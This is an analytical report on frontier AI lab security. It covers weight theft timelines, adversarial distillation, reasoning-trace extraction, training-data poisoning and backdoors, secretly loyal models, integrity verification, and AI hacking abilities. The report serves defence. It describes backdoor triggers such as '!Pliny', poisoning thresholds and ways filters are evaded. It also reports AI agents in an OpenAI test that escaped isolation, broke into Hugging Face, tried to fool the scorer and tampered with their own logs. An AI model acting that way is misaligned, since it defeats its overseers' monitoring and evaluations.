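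If Anthropic's earliest date is right and the Task Force meets its own target, the most valuable models will lack top-level protection for one to nearly three years. If the models don't arrive until 2028 and SL5 is ready early that year, there may be no gap. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, expects a gap and says that on the default path SL5 will probably not exist before AI can automate AI research.

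A rough calculation shows how much a delay would matter. Suppose that the critical models are equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2029, that SL5 is equally likely to be ready at any time in 2028 or 2029, and that the two dates are independent. SL5 then comes first about one time in three, and otherwise it arrives an average of 13 months after the models. If SL5 slips by a year, it comes first one time in 12, and otherwise arrives an average of 20 months after them. The six months needed to switch it on would add to these delays.

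### How reliable the estimates are

Nobody has built a data centre that meets this standard while making full use of a frontier model, so these are all expert guesses. The oldest comes from RAND's 2023 interim report. Jeffrey Ladish told an audience in early 2024 that, according to that report, some of the necessary research might take up to five years. He didn't know enough to say whether the figure was right and hoped someone would prove it wrong. Counted from 2023, this upper estimate would run to 2028.

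The Task Force's date comes from the people who know the problem best, but it is a target, and it has been approaching more slowly than it should. In May 2025 Thiergart wanted labs to have the option of SL5 within three years, and said the effort was "probably about three years late". The March 2026 draft sets a target of 2028 or 2029. The midpoint of that range, the start of 2029, was still nearly three years away after ten months of work.

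Anthropic's own assessments provide a partly independent check. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype to learn how much isolation would slow its researchers, but had not focused on the physical security that isolation would also need. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", but has given no date for full isolation. The agreement between security specialists and Anthropic that this will take a long time is weaker evidence than it looks, because both have an interest in that conclusion. Specialists get more support for a large programme, and a lab that finds isolation infeasible avoids paying for it.

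Brundage hopes the experts are too pessimistic, as people were in 2020 when they said COVID vaccines would take many years, but admits that this hope has no very solid basis. Vaccine makers overlapped stages they normally complete in sequence, and governments paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished. Labs and governments might save time in a similar way by ordering shielding, reforming vetting and specifying chips all at once, without waiting for a finished standard.

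The comparison with vaccines fails at the end of the process. Researchers can learn within months whether a vaccine works by comparing infections in two groups, but a lab can't count the thefts that its new security measures prevented, and the best attackers would leave no trace of the ones that succeeded. Vaccine makers could also add factories to produce more doses of a working design, whereas more money can't add a missing feature to a chip once its final design has gone to manufacturing. About two years after Brundage wrote, the two labs with reported ratings are still at or just below SL3. A concerted effort might beat the estimates, but none has started on the scale that Nevo describes, so 2028 looks optimistic.

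### Protection in the meantime

Labs can get a good part of the benefit without new buildings or chips. With their current equipment, they can cap outgoing data and let only a few people approve transfers. At the yearly rates implied by the earlier example of a top-priority operation, a strict cap would reduce the risk of theft during a one-year gap from 50% to about 23%.

A lab can also protect one model before it protects the whole company. Nevo's pilot sites would suit an unreleased research model with few users, and converting an existing secure building may be quicker than constructing one. Under the SL5 draft, fewer of the building rules would apply if the lab only wants to stop theft of weights and encryption keys, and more would apply if it also wants to prevent sabotage or protect algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that labs can meaningfully improve their protection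 of those secrets at every security level, although the top two levels might need years of preparation and government support.

Anthropic has promised to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, a few months after the earliest date it gives for the models that most need the protection. In October it added goals for the physical security of its data centres. It has redacted parts of the plan, so outsiders can't tell how much of the list would stop a state. In the worked example, a three-year gap would leave a 54% risk of theft even with a strict cap, mostly through the hardware and the people who approve transfers.

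## What leaks even when the weights are safe

A lab could keep its weights inside the data centre and still lose much of what makes them valuable. Rivals can train on the answers a model gives to customers, hire people who know how the lab built it, or wait for someone to publish a comparable model. If these routes give a rival nearly everything that stealing the weights would, expensive protection for the weights achieves little.

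### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Labs often do this with their own models. For example, Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

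A rival can do the same without permission. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a think tank in Washington, describes the methods, which fit together roughly like this:

1. The rival chooses a skill, such as repairing software, and prepares a large number of tasks that require it.
2. It sends the tasks to the teacher through many accounts and saves the answers. If it can, it also saves the reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model produces before it answers.
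3. It removes duplicates and mistakes, often by asking the teacher to check the data.
4. It trains its own model to imitate the answers, adjusting the weights so that each successive word of the teacher's text becomes more probable.
5. It gives the student harder problems, has the teacher grade the attempts, and rewards the student for the good ones.

The student learns only the skills the rival asked about, and the rival must start with a capable model of its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that the result depends partly on how many outputs the rival can collect and how much computing power it has for training.

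A product open to the public invites distillation because the lab sells the outputs a rival needs for training. A request to fix a program looks the same whether the sender wants the program or the training data. Upload limits don't help, since they have to let customers' answers through. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. CNAS cites an estimate that these exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 0.7 to 1.8 terabytes of text, and the upper end is nearly as much data as a two-terabyte model.

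### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), the agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The targets allegedly included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

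Anthropic's own count is higher. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, more than nine times the February total for three companies.

Most of the alleged methods make the companies look like many ordinary customers. The companies spread their requests over the labs' own services, cloud providers and resellers that strip out information about the user. To get around the ban on customers in China, they use a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. When a lab blocks one route, software switches to another, and the companies test the answers for signs that the lab has tampered with them.

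The agencies recommend three defences:

- Labs should look for suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum.
- They should subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less.
- They should share intelligence with each other, with cloud companies and with resellers, because each sees only part of a campaign.

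All three would help, but each has a drawback. Toner warns that measures against distillation will probably also catch legitimate customers, and a customer who gets subtly worse answers may never find out why. Sharing intelligence conflicts with promises of privacy. Amazon's cloud service, for instance, guarantees that it doesn't pass users' inputs or the models' outputs to the models' developers.

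The evidence that distillation happens on a large scale is strong, since several American companies and the government describe similar campaigns. It is much less clear how much distillation helps. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Toner had told senators in April that it was unlikely to be the primary reason Chinese developers keep up, and that Chinese researchers are innovative. The agencies may have secret evidence, but they published no measurement to support their claim. They also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release it until September 2025. CNAS, which favours strong action against distillation, concedes that measuring the effect directly would require training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions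 of dollars.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The commerce ministry is right about the technique, but that doesn't answer the allegations about fraudulent accounts and disguised traffic.

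### Stealing a model's reasoning

Labs usually show customers a summary of a model's reasoning and hide the full record, partly because the full record, which includes approaches the model tried and abandoned, is better training data. OpenAI tested this by training student models on coding and defensive security tasks. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students trained on the exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries.

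Labs have found it difficult to hide their models' reasoning. In August 2026 researchers showed they could recover encrypted reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models by feeding it to a weaker model from the same company. OpenAI added protections that month, but *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security firm Xint had found a way around them. Xint passed a newer OpenAI model's hidden reasoning to an older one through a feature that condenses long conversations, and the older model revealed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint argued that the flaw made large-scale distillation possible, but didn't report training a model on what it recovered.

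Others were already trying to get such records. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign, begun in early July, in which the operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to obtain protected reasoning. They did not break the encryption or enter a database. A lab could pass every test of its weight security during such a campaign.

O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, a million attempts would yield 540,000 records from the older model and 2,000 from the newer one. Distillation requires large amounts of data, so a defence that stops most attempts is useful even when some get through, whereas a thief needs to steal the weights only once. The 0.2% rate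 may rise, because it covers only the attacks that OpenAI tested, and the August protections had missed Xint's method. O'Shei also objects that customers need to see the reasoning to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

### Why algorithmic secrets are harder to keep

Labs can at least detect and slow distillation, but they have much less control over what their researchers know. Toner notes that researchers often carry these short secrets in their heads when they change jobs, and the measures that make weights hard to copy can't stop that.

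Written secrets leak too, and prosecution is slow. Linwei Ding took large amounts of confidential information from Google in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the company's AI chips. His conviction for economic espionage, the first in an AI case, came in January 2026, long after any recipient could have used the information. Secrets can also leak through suppliers. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American labs.

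A lab can divide its research into compartments, so that each person knows only part of it. But if 20 people know an important method and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will leave that year (1 − 0.9^20). Most people who leave will not hand over secrets to a foreign state, and many will honour their agreements with the lab, but the lab has to rely on their discretion.

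Compartments also slow research because fewer people can see a problem and suggest a solution. If they slowed a lab's progress by 20%, the lab would lose about 2.4 months a year, a large part of any lead measured in months. Brundage, otherwise an optimist about security, expects that protecting a big fraction of algorithmic secrets will be too burdensome, though some may be worth protecting for a while.

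### The restricted cryptographic findings

The labs' models now also produce findings that the labs keep secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These are flaws in the mathematics itself. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The labs see no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

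Protecting the weights helps protect these findings, because someone who stole the model might be able to find the weaknesses again. But it does not protect the written mathematics. From the announcement alone, other researchers now know that there is something to find and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look.

Secrecy probably can't last long in this case. Two companies made the discoveries separately, so a third with similar models could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Keeping the findings secret until then would let them protect themselves, but organisations that take longer to replace their cryptography would still be exposed.

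### Brundage's reply and the seven-month gap

Brundage accepts that distillation is hard to prevent and that secrets leak, but still thinks weights are worth protecting, for two reasons. First, distilled models fall short of their teachers. DeepSeek may have partly distilled R1 from OpenAI's o1, but R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests. Second, algorithmic secrets matter only to someone who can use them on chips to make better weights or get more out of existing ones. Brundage argues that it ultimately matters who has the most capable weights.

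The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones offers a partial test. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so how far Chinese models trail American ones is a reasonable substitute. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* puts that lag at about seven months on average since 2023, and Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, estimated seven to eight months in May 2026. Banerjee argues that stealing weights would gain a thief little if the gap were a couple of months, and both estimates are well above that. Rosen and Covino also estimate that the performance of models doubles every four months. At that rate, a model seven months behind has about 30% of the leader's performance.

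The seven-month gap supports Brundage's conclusion better than it supports the argument about quality. A rival can start distilling a public model only when the lab releases it, and then has to collect data, train and test, so even a perfect copy would arrive months late. The rival can start quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during one of MiniMax's campaigns, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The gap could mean that the copies are poor, or that they are good copies of older models. Either way, a state that stole the weights on the day of release would gain about seven months.

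Weights also contain abilities that customers cannot reach. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 is the restricted Mythos 5 model with filters added, so distillation through the public service would mostly copy what the filters allow and miss much of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot may still have gained some of that ability indirectly, because ordinary programming and defensive security work teach related skills.

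Stolen secrets do require chips to be useful, but this offers limited comfort about China, which has enough chips to use a stolen method on a large scale. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that puts the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. If American labs had a secret method that doubled what they got from each chip, their effective advantage would be 10.6 to 1. If the method leaked, that advantage would fall back to 5.3 to 1, which would still leave the United States well ahead.

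### What weight security still protects against a state and against criminals

Securing the weights preserves part of the American lead over a rival state. For a public model, that lead is now seven months, and nobody knows how long it would be if nothing leaked. If stealing the weights would erase those seven months, protecting them preserves about 58% of the lead if it would have been 12 months without leaks, or 39% if it would have been 18. This assumes that no state has already stolen the weights.

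Securing the weights keeps much more of its value when the lab keeps the model to itself. If a lab uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and rivals take seven months to match it after its release, a state that stole it at the start would gain 13 months. Distillation can't shorten the first six months unless someone gets unauthorised access, though leaked secrets might. The extra time would be worth most with Banerjee's hypothetical model, which makes AI research five times faster. Seven months at that speed would produce almost three years of progress at the ordinary rate. Strict protection against states is therefore easiest to justify for unreleased research models, which are also the best suited to upload limits.

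A criminal group has fewer alternatives to stolen weights. It can't afford to train a frontier model, so algorithmic secrets are useful to it mainly to sell, and large-scale distillation is beyond most groups. Its realistic substitute is an open-weight model, which it can download for free and strip of safeguards. Weight security keeps nearly all its value against criminals until a comparable open-weight model appears, which at the recent pace is about seven months after release. Distillation may help bring that date forward, because the companies accused of it publish many of their models. Abilities that filters keep out of the distilled data may take longer to reach criminals. The cryptographic findings are an exception, because a group that obtained the written description might not need a frontier model.

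## Sabotage and tampering, by people and by AI agents

Unlike theft, which gives someone else a copy of what a lab has, tampering changes the lab's own copy. The attacker doesn't need to move anything large out of the data centre, so an upload limit doesn't prevent tampering, and the change can be tiny. Schneier's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* cites a 2023 case in which a corrupted database file forced the US aviation regulator to halt all departing flights.

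That failure was at least obvious, whereas a tampered model might seem to work normally for months. Reviewers can read ordinary software line by line, but a model learns from data, and nobody can yet read the resulting weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

### Disruption, backdoors and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank IAPS, distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A saboteur might poison a model so that it reasons badly or costs more to run, or plant bugs that slow down training. States have sabotaged weapons programmes in similar ways, with Stuxnet and with the CIA's Operation Merlin, which fed Iran flawed designs for a nuclear weapon.

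Labs measure performance constantly, so they have a good chance of noticing that a model has got worse, though they may not find out why. In an essay for The Substrate, a newsletter by IAPS staff, Banerjee adds that an attack could harm real work without lowering benchmark scores.

The crudest kind of subversion is a political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when it meets a particular trigger. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence poisoning a coding model in 2028 so that it writes subtly insecure code whenever it recognises an American project. The developer finds out nine months later, and by then nobody can trust any software updated since the model's release.

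Banerjee doubts this scenario, because testing would probably set off such a common trigger. A rare phrase is easier to hide but affects only code that contains it, so the attacker would have to plant it in each target. Banerjee sees more danger in future models with a password that removes all safeguards for whoever knows it, or a trigger that AI agents pass to each other in ordinary messages, like a computer worm.

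*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances someone's interests while concealing this from others with a legitimate stake, including its developer. Such a model needs no trigger. Banerjee considers this the most severe long-term threat if training can reliably instil a loyalty and outsiders can't easily prove that it is there. These two assumptions are in slight tension, because an attacker would want to test whether the loyalty had taken hold and a defender might be able to run the same test, although the attacker has the advantage of knowing what to test for.

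The likely attackers also differ between tampering and weight theft. For tampering, Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely and largely dismiss criminals, who would make little money from it. They add the lab's own executives, who don't need to steal a model they already control but might want to make it secretly loyal to them. An executive can often override security controls or present unusual access as a business need.

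### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The bigger models did not need more of these documents, although they were trained on more data.

At about 1,150 tokens each, 250 documents contain roughly 287,000 tokens. Banerjee and Aarne apply the 250-document figure to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. If the lab's filters catch 99.9% of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as many, or 250,000, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. If the filters catch 99%, the attacker needs 25,000.

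A state could easily publish that much. Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites, has published millions of articles, but Banerjee found no good evidence that they had changed how models behave. In a preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the disinformation, and the few references to Pravda sites appeared mostly on topics with little reliable coverage. An attacker who publishes on the open web can't control whether the lab will use the text or whether later training will undo its effect. The hypothetical model is also nearly 400 times larger than the largest one in the experiment, so the 250-document figure may not apply to it.

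The evidence on the best-known real case is unclear. Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that later let users bypass DeepSeek R1's safeguards. In the earlier Substrate essay, Banerjee knew of no evidence that Pliny had deliberately poisoned repositories, and described an accident in which xAI's Grok 4 had trained on so many of Pliny's posts that typing "!Pliny" was enough to switch off its safeguards. If the Grok account is right, one person accidentally created a working backdoor in a commercial model.

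An insider who can reach the data for the later stages of training has better odds, because the insider can study the filters first. Some poison also looks harmless to any filter:

- Researchers had a model that was prompted to like owls write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to like owls too. This works only if both models share the same base model, so it mainly threatens labs that train on their own models' output.
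- Another team trained a model to behave like the good Terminator of the second film. Told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the evil Terminator's goals. Neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour was in the training data.
- In an attack called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

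Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects any of the three.

### Karnofsky's case for emphasising integrity

Banerjee argues that integrity is the neglected part of lab security. Labs work hard to prevent outages because outages cost them money. RAND's 2024 report gave labs a framework for preventing theft, but no equivalent exists for tampering.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has a different reason for shifting attention to integrity. He argues that one lab can do good by preventing sabotage even if its rivals are careless. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he imagines ten companies with similar models. If three of them become impossible to rob, a state can still steal from one of the others, so the world gains little. But if attackers sabotage seven of the ten,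 customers can switch to the three that are still reliable.

The earlier example of four labs illustrates this. If each has an 85% chance of avoiding theft, the chance that none loses a model is only 52%. The chance that at least one avoids tampering, given the same 85% for each lab, is 99.95% if the risks are independent. A 5% risk that one shared supplier compromises all four would lower that to about 95%.

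Customers benefit only if they can tell which models are clean. If seven of ten have a backdoor and nobody knows which, a customer who picks at random has a 70% chance of getting a bad one. Karnofsky's argument is also weaker for the worst cases. Customers can abandon a model that writes insecure code, but a very capable model that is secretly helping someone seize power could do so even while three clean models are on sale. The least secure lab therefore matters most for that danger, as it does for theft, unless the clean models help expose the compromised one.

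### Checking the data, the code and the training run

A lab can make its training data hard to alter secretly by keeping it in storage that nobody can overwrite, recording where each item came from and which filters it passed through, and requiring two people to approve any change. It can also store a hash of each file, a short number that is calculated from the file's contents and changes if they do. These records can show that nobody has altered a web page since the lab collected it, but not that the page was harmless to begin with.

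With good records, a lab could run the whole dataset through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, as Banerjee suggests. This could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. Processing the text again would alone take about a third of the computing power used to train on it. The check would also miss a trigger that never appears in the data, like the year 1984 in the Terminator experiment.

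For code, the usual defences are signed and reproducible builds. The lab's machines run only programs signed with an approved key. Two separate machines also build each program from the same source code, and any difference between the results shows that something has interfered with one of them. This comparison doesn't work for training, because the same code and data usually produce slightly different weights each time. Banerjee and Aarne want research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly.

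Even then, checking would take a lot of storage and computation. Suppose a two-terabyte model goes through 100,000 updates in training. Saving the weights after each update would take 200 petabytes. Saving them after every thousandth update would take 200 terabytes, which is manageable, and an auditor could repeat some of the 100 stretches of training between saves. Repeating ten of them would give a 10% chance of catching an attacker who had interfered with only one stretch.

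Two-person review is much cheaper, but its benefit depends on the reviewers being independent. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a well-disguised change, two independent reviewers will both miss it 4% of the time. Two copies of one AI model with the same blind spot could both miss it nearly 20% of the time, so replacing human reviewers with AI may remove much of the benefit of a second review.

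Labs can also examine the finished model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and the training data, and a team that could only question the model failed. Most outside auditors and nearly all customers can also only question the model.

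Checking samples of the data is a poor substitute. Anthropic used to review a representative sample of its later training data for conflicts with its constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the review found nothing that other checks had missed, so Anthropic no longer runs it routinely. Sampling can reveal common problems but is likely to miss rare poisoned documents. If a dataset contains 250 of them, a random sample of 0.1% has a 22% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

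### Checking that the right model answered

Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so their integrity becomes much easier to check. A lab can sign the approved file and regularly compare its hash with that of the model in use. This should catch an attacker who swaps in a poisoned model, unless the attacker also controls the check.

A correct file on the server doesn't prove that the answers came from it, because an intruder might send requests to another model or alter the answers on the way. Inference verification closes this gap (inference means running a finished model). One method works like this:

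1. The server records each request, the answer and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
2. A trusted machine with the approved weights reruns some of the requests using the same seeds.
3. The lab compares the two sets of answers. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers differently, but larger ones suggest different weights, a fault or interference.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed such checks mainly to slow the theft of weights. A mathematical proof of each answer would give more certainty, but Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing proof systems require a prohibitive amount of extra computation.

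In October 2026 Anthropic announced a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, the text fragments its machines send each other, so that the receiving machine can detect any alteration in transit. The signing has already detected one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch".

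This is encouraging because the signing covers all of a large company's internal traffic and is sensitive enough to catch a rare fault. But it does not show whether the signing would work against a determined attacker, who might take over the signing machine. Anthropic has not published how many outputs the prototype checks or how often it is wrong.

*AViD Workshop 2026* points out that verification could also let an outside auditor confirm that the model in use is the one evaluators tested. That would help Karnofsky's careful lab show customers that nobody has swapped its model. But a backdoored model would still pass, because its answers do come from the approved weights.

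A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses Claude Fable's system card of 9 June, which disclosed that a separate classifier would check for customers using the model to develop frontier AI and would silently make the model's work worse. Anthropic's terms forbid that use, and nobody had tampered with anything. But a customer couldn't have distinguished this from sabotage, so Forethought wants labs to give guarantees about how a model behaves in use as well as how they train it.

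### AI agents as insiders

Labs increasingly give AI agents the access of a trusted engineer to write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next model. Karnofsky warns that once AI does most of the research, it will be well placed to put backdoors and loyalties into its successors. An outside attacker who has subverted one model could then spread the damage to later models without breaking in again.

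*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) argues that organisations should apply personnel security, the established practice of managing risk from trusted staff, to AI systems, and complains that the two fields barely interact. Some measures transfer easily, such as giving newcomers little access at first. But an agent has no past employers, so vetting doesn't transfer, and prosecution doesn't deter it. Unlike one engineer's dishonesty, a flaw in one agent is also likely to be present in thousands of copies. But a lab can put an agent through the same temptation many times before trusting it, record everything it does and often read its reasoning.

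In July 2026 OpenAI learned how much damage AI agents inside a lab could do. It was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype in an isolated environment, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The agents escaped the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) at first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions.

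The evaluators METR and Redwood Research concluded instead that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automatic scorer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions.

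The agents also tampered with OpenAI's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained administrator control of parts of its research systems and replaced a trusted piece of internal software with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that anything else ran the replacement.

OpenAI had several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the test but decided not to stop it. On 5 July they found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew of and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

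The environment was meant to be isolated, but the agents shared a service for installing software, which gave them a way to communicate and escape. OpenAI concluded that labs need several independent controls, because agents will find a single mistake. It later found that its normal product settings could make behaviour like the prototype's more than 100 times rarer, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Known safeguards might have worked, but a lab has to remove some of them to learn what a model can do, so test environments need stronger containment than ordinary products.

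The agents seem to have wanted only a good score, which is far from a lasting secret loyalty. Still, after July, a lab can't rely on models being unable to tamper with its training. A month earlier, Banerjee and Aarne had written that current models probably lacked the intelligence and agency to do so.

By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development work, with AI searching them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. It calls this goal "eyes on everything". The OpenAI case suggests that the agents being monitored must be unable to edit those records, and that alerts must be few enough for staff to take seriously. Suppose the system reviews a million agent sessions a day, one of them malicious, and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand. Staff would get about 1,000 alerts a day, and at most one would be real.

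### How far these methods reach

Known methods protect a finished model against tampering at least as well as they protect it against theft, and most of what a lab needs is ordinary engineering. A lab can easily check for changes by comparing hashes. If it finds any, it can restore a clean copy, whereas it can never take back stolen weights.

Tampering during training is a much harder problem. The 250 documents in the backdoor experiment come to about a megabyte of text, well over a million times smaller than a two-terabyte model, so no limit on volume could keep them out. A lab has to judge how the data will affect the model, and the best attacks defeat every filter that Banerjee and Aarne know of. Isolated networks and vetting would make it harder for a spy to reach the later training data, but the lab would still import trillions of words from outside.

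Defenders do have some advantages. A lab can test a model for as long as it likes before release and discard data it doesn't trust, while an outside attacker usually can't rehearse on the real model. Banerjee also thinks defenders have structural advantages against secret loyalties but, in a report with Aarne, rates all the main defences as significantly underdeveloped.

Labs could at least measure how exposed they are. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples to see whether the filters catch them, and having specialist companies try to poison frontier models in organised exercises. If a lab planted 1,000 disguised samples and its filters missed 100, its catch rate would be 90%, far below the 99.9% in the worked example. An attacker would then need to publish only 2,500 documents.

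## How AI changes the balance between attack and defence

RAND's security levels rank attackers by the people, time and money they can put into an operation. AI makes that ranking less reliable, because a hacking agent can now do days of skilled work for a few hundred dollars. Defenders also get cheap labour for jobs they have always skimped on, such as reading every log. Attackers can use new abilities sooner than defenders can. Optimists expect AI to help defenders more overall, making labs much easier to secure than past breaches suggest, and they may eventually be right.

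### What models could do by the end of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds practice networks called cyber ranges and has models try to break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, and also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10.

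AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI lab more than the earlier ranges did. AISI gave it stronger controls and did not deliberately include a route through it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

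The models had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research network's chief administrator account, and got no other guidance. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they formed and tested hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At the lower price, the $1,000 that RAND allots to an amateur would pay for five such attacks, and a standard state operation's $10 million would pay for nearly 60,000. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), though that result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

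A frontier lab should be a harder target than Zero Energy. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to alarms. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that guards credentials, and the software lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. OpenAI's safeguards were off, so an ordinary customer couldn't simply repeat the attack. For theft of weights, the biggest difference is the size of what has to be stolen. The models were after a 16-byte password hash, so they never had to get anything large past a monitored exit.

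The models are also much better at breaking into systems than at evading detection. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model consistently exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%.

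If the model had to get past five independent detectors to carry out a theft, and evaded each one 52% of the time, about 4% of attempts would go unnoticed. But attempts take little effort, and 18 of them would give an even chance that at least one went unnoticed. Detection therefore protects a lab only if somebody acts on the early alarms.

In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its forthcoming model, Astra. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches that level if it can, for instance, build working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help.

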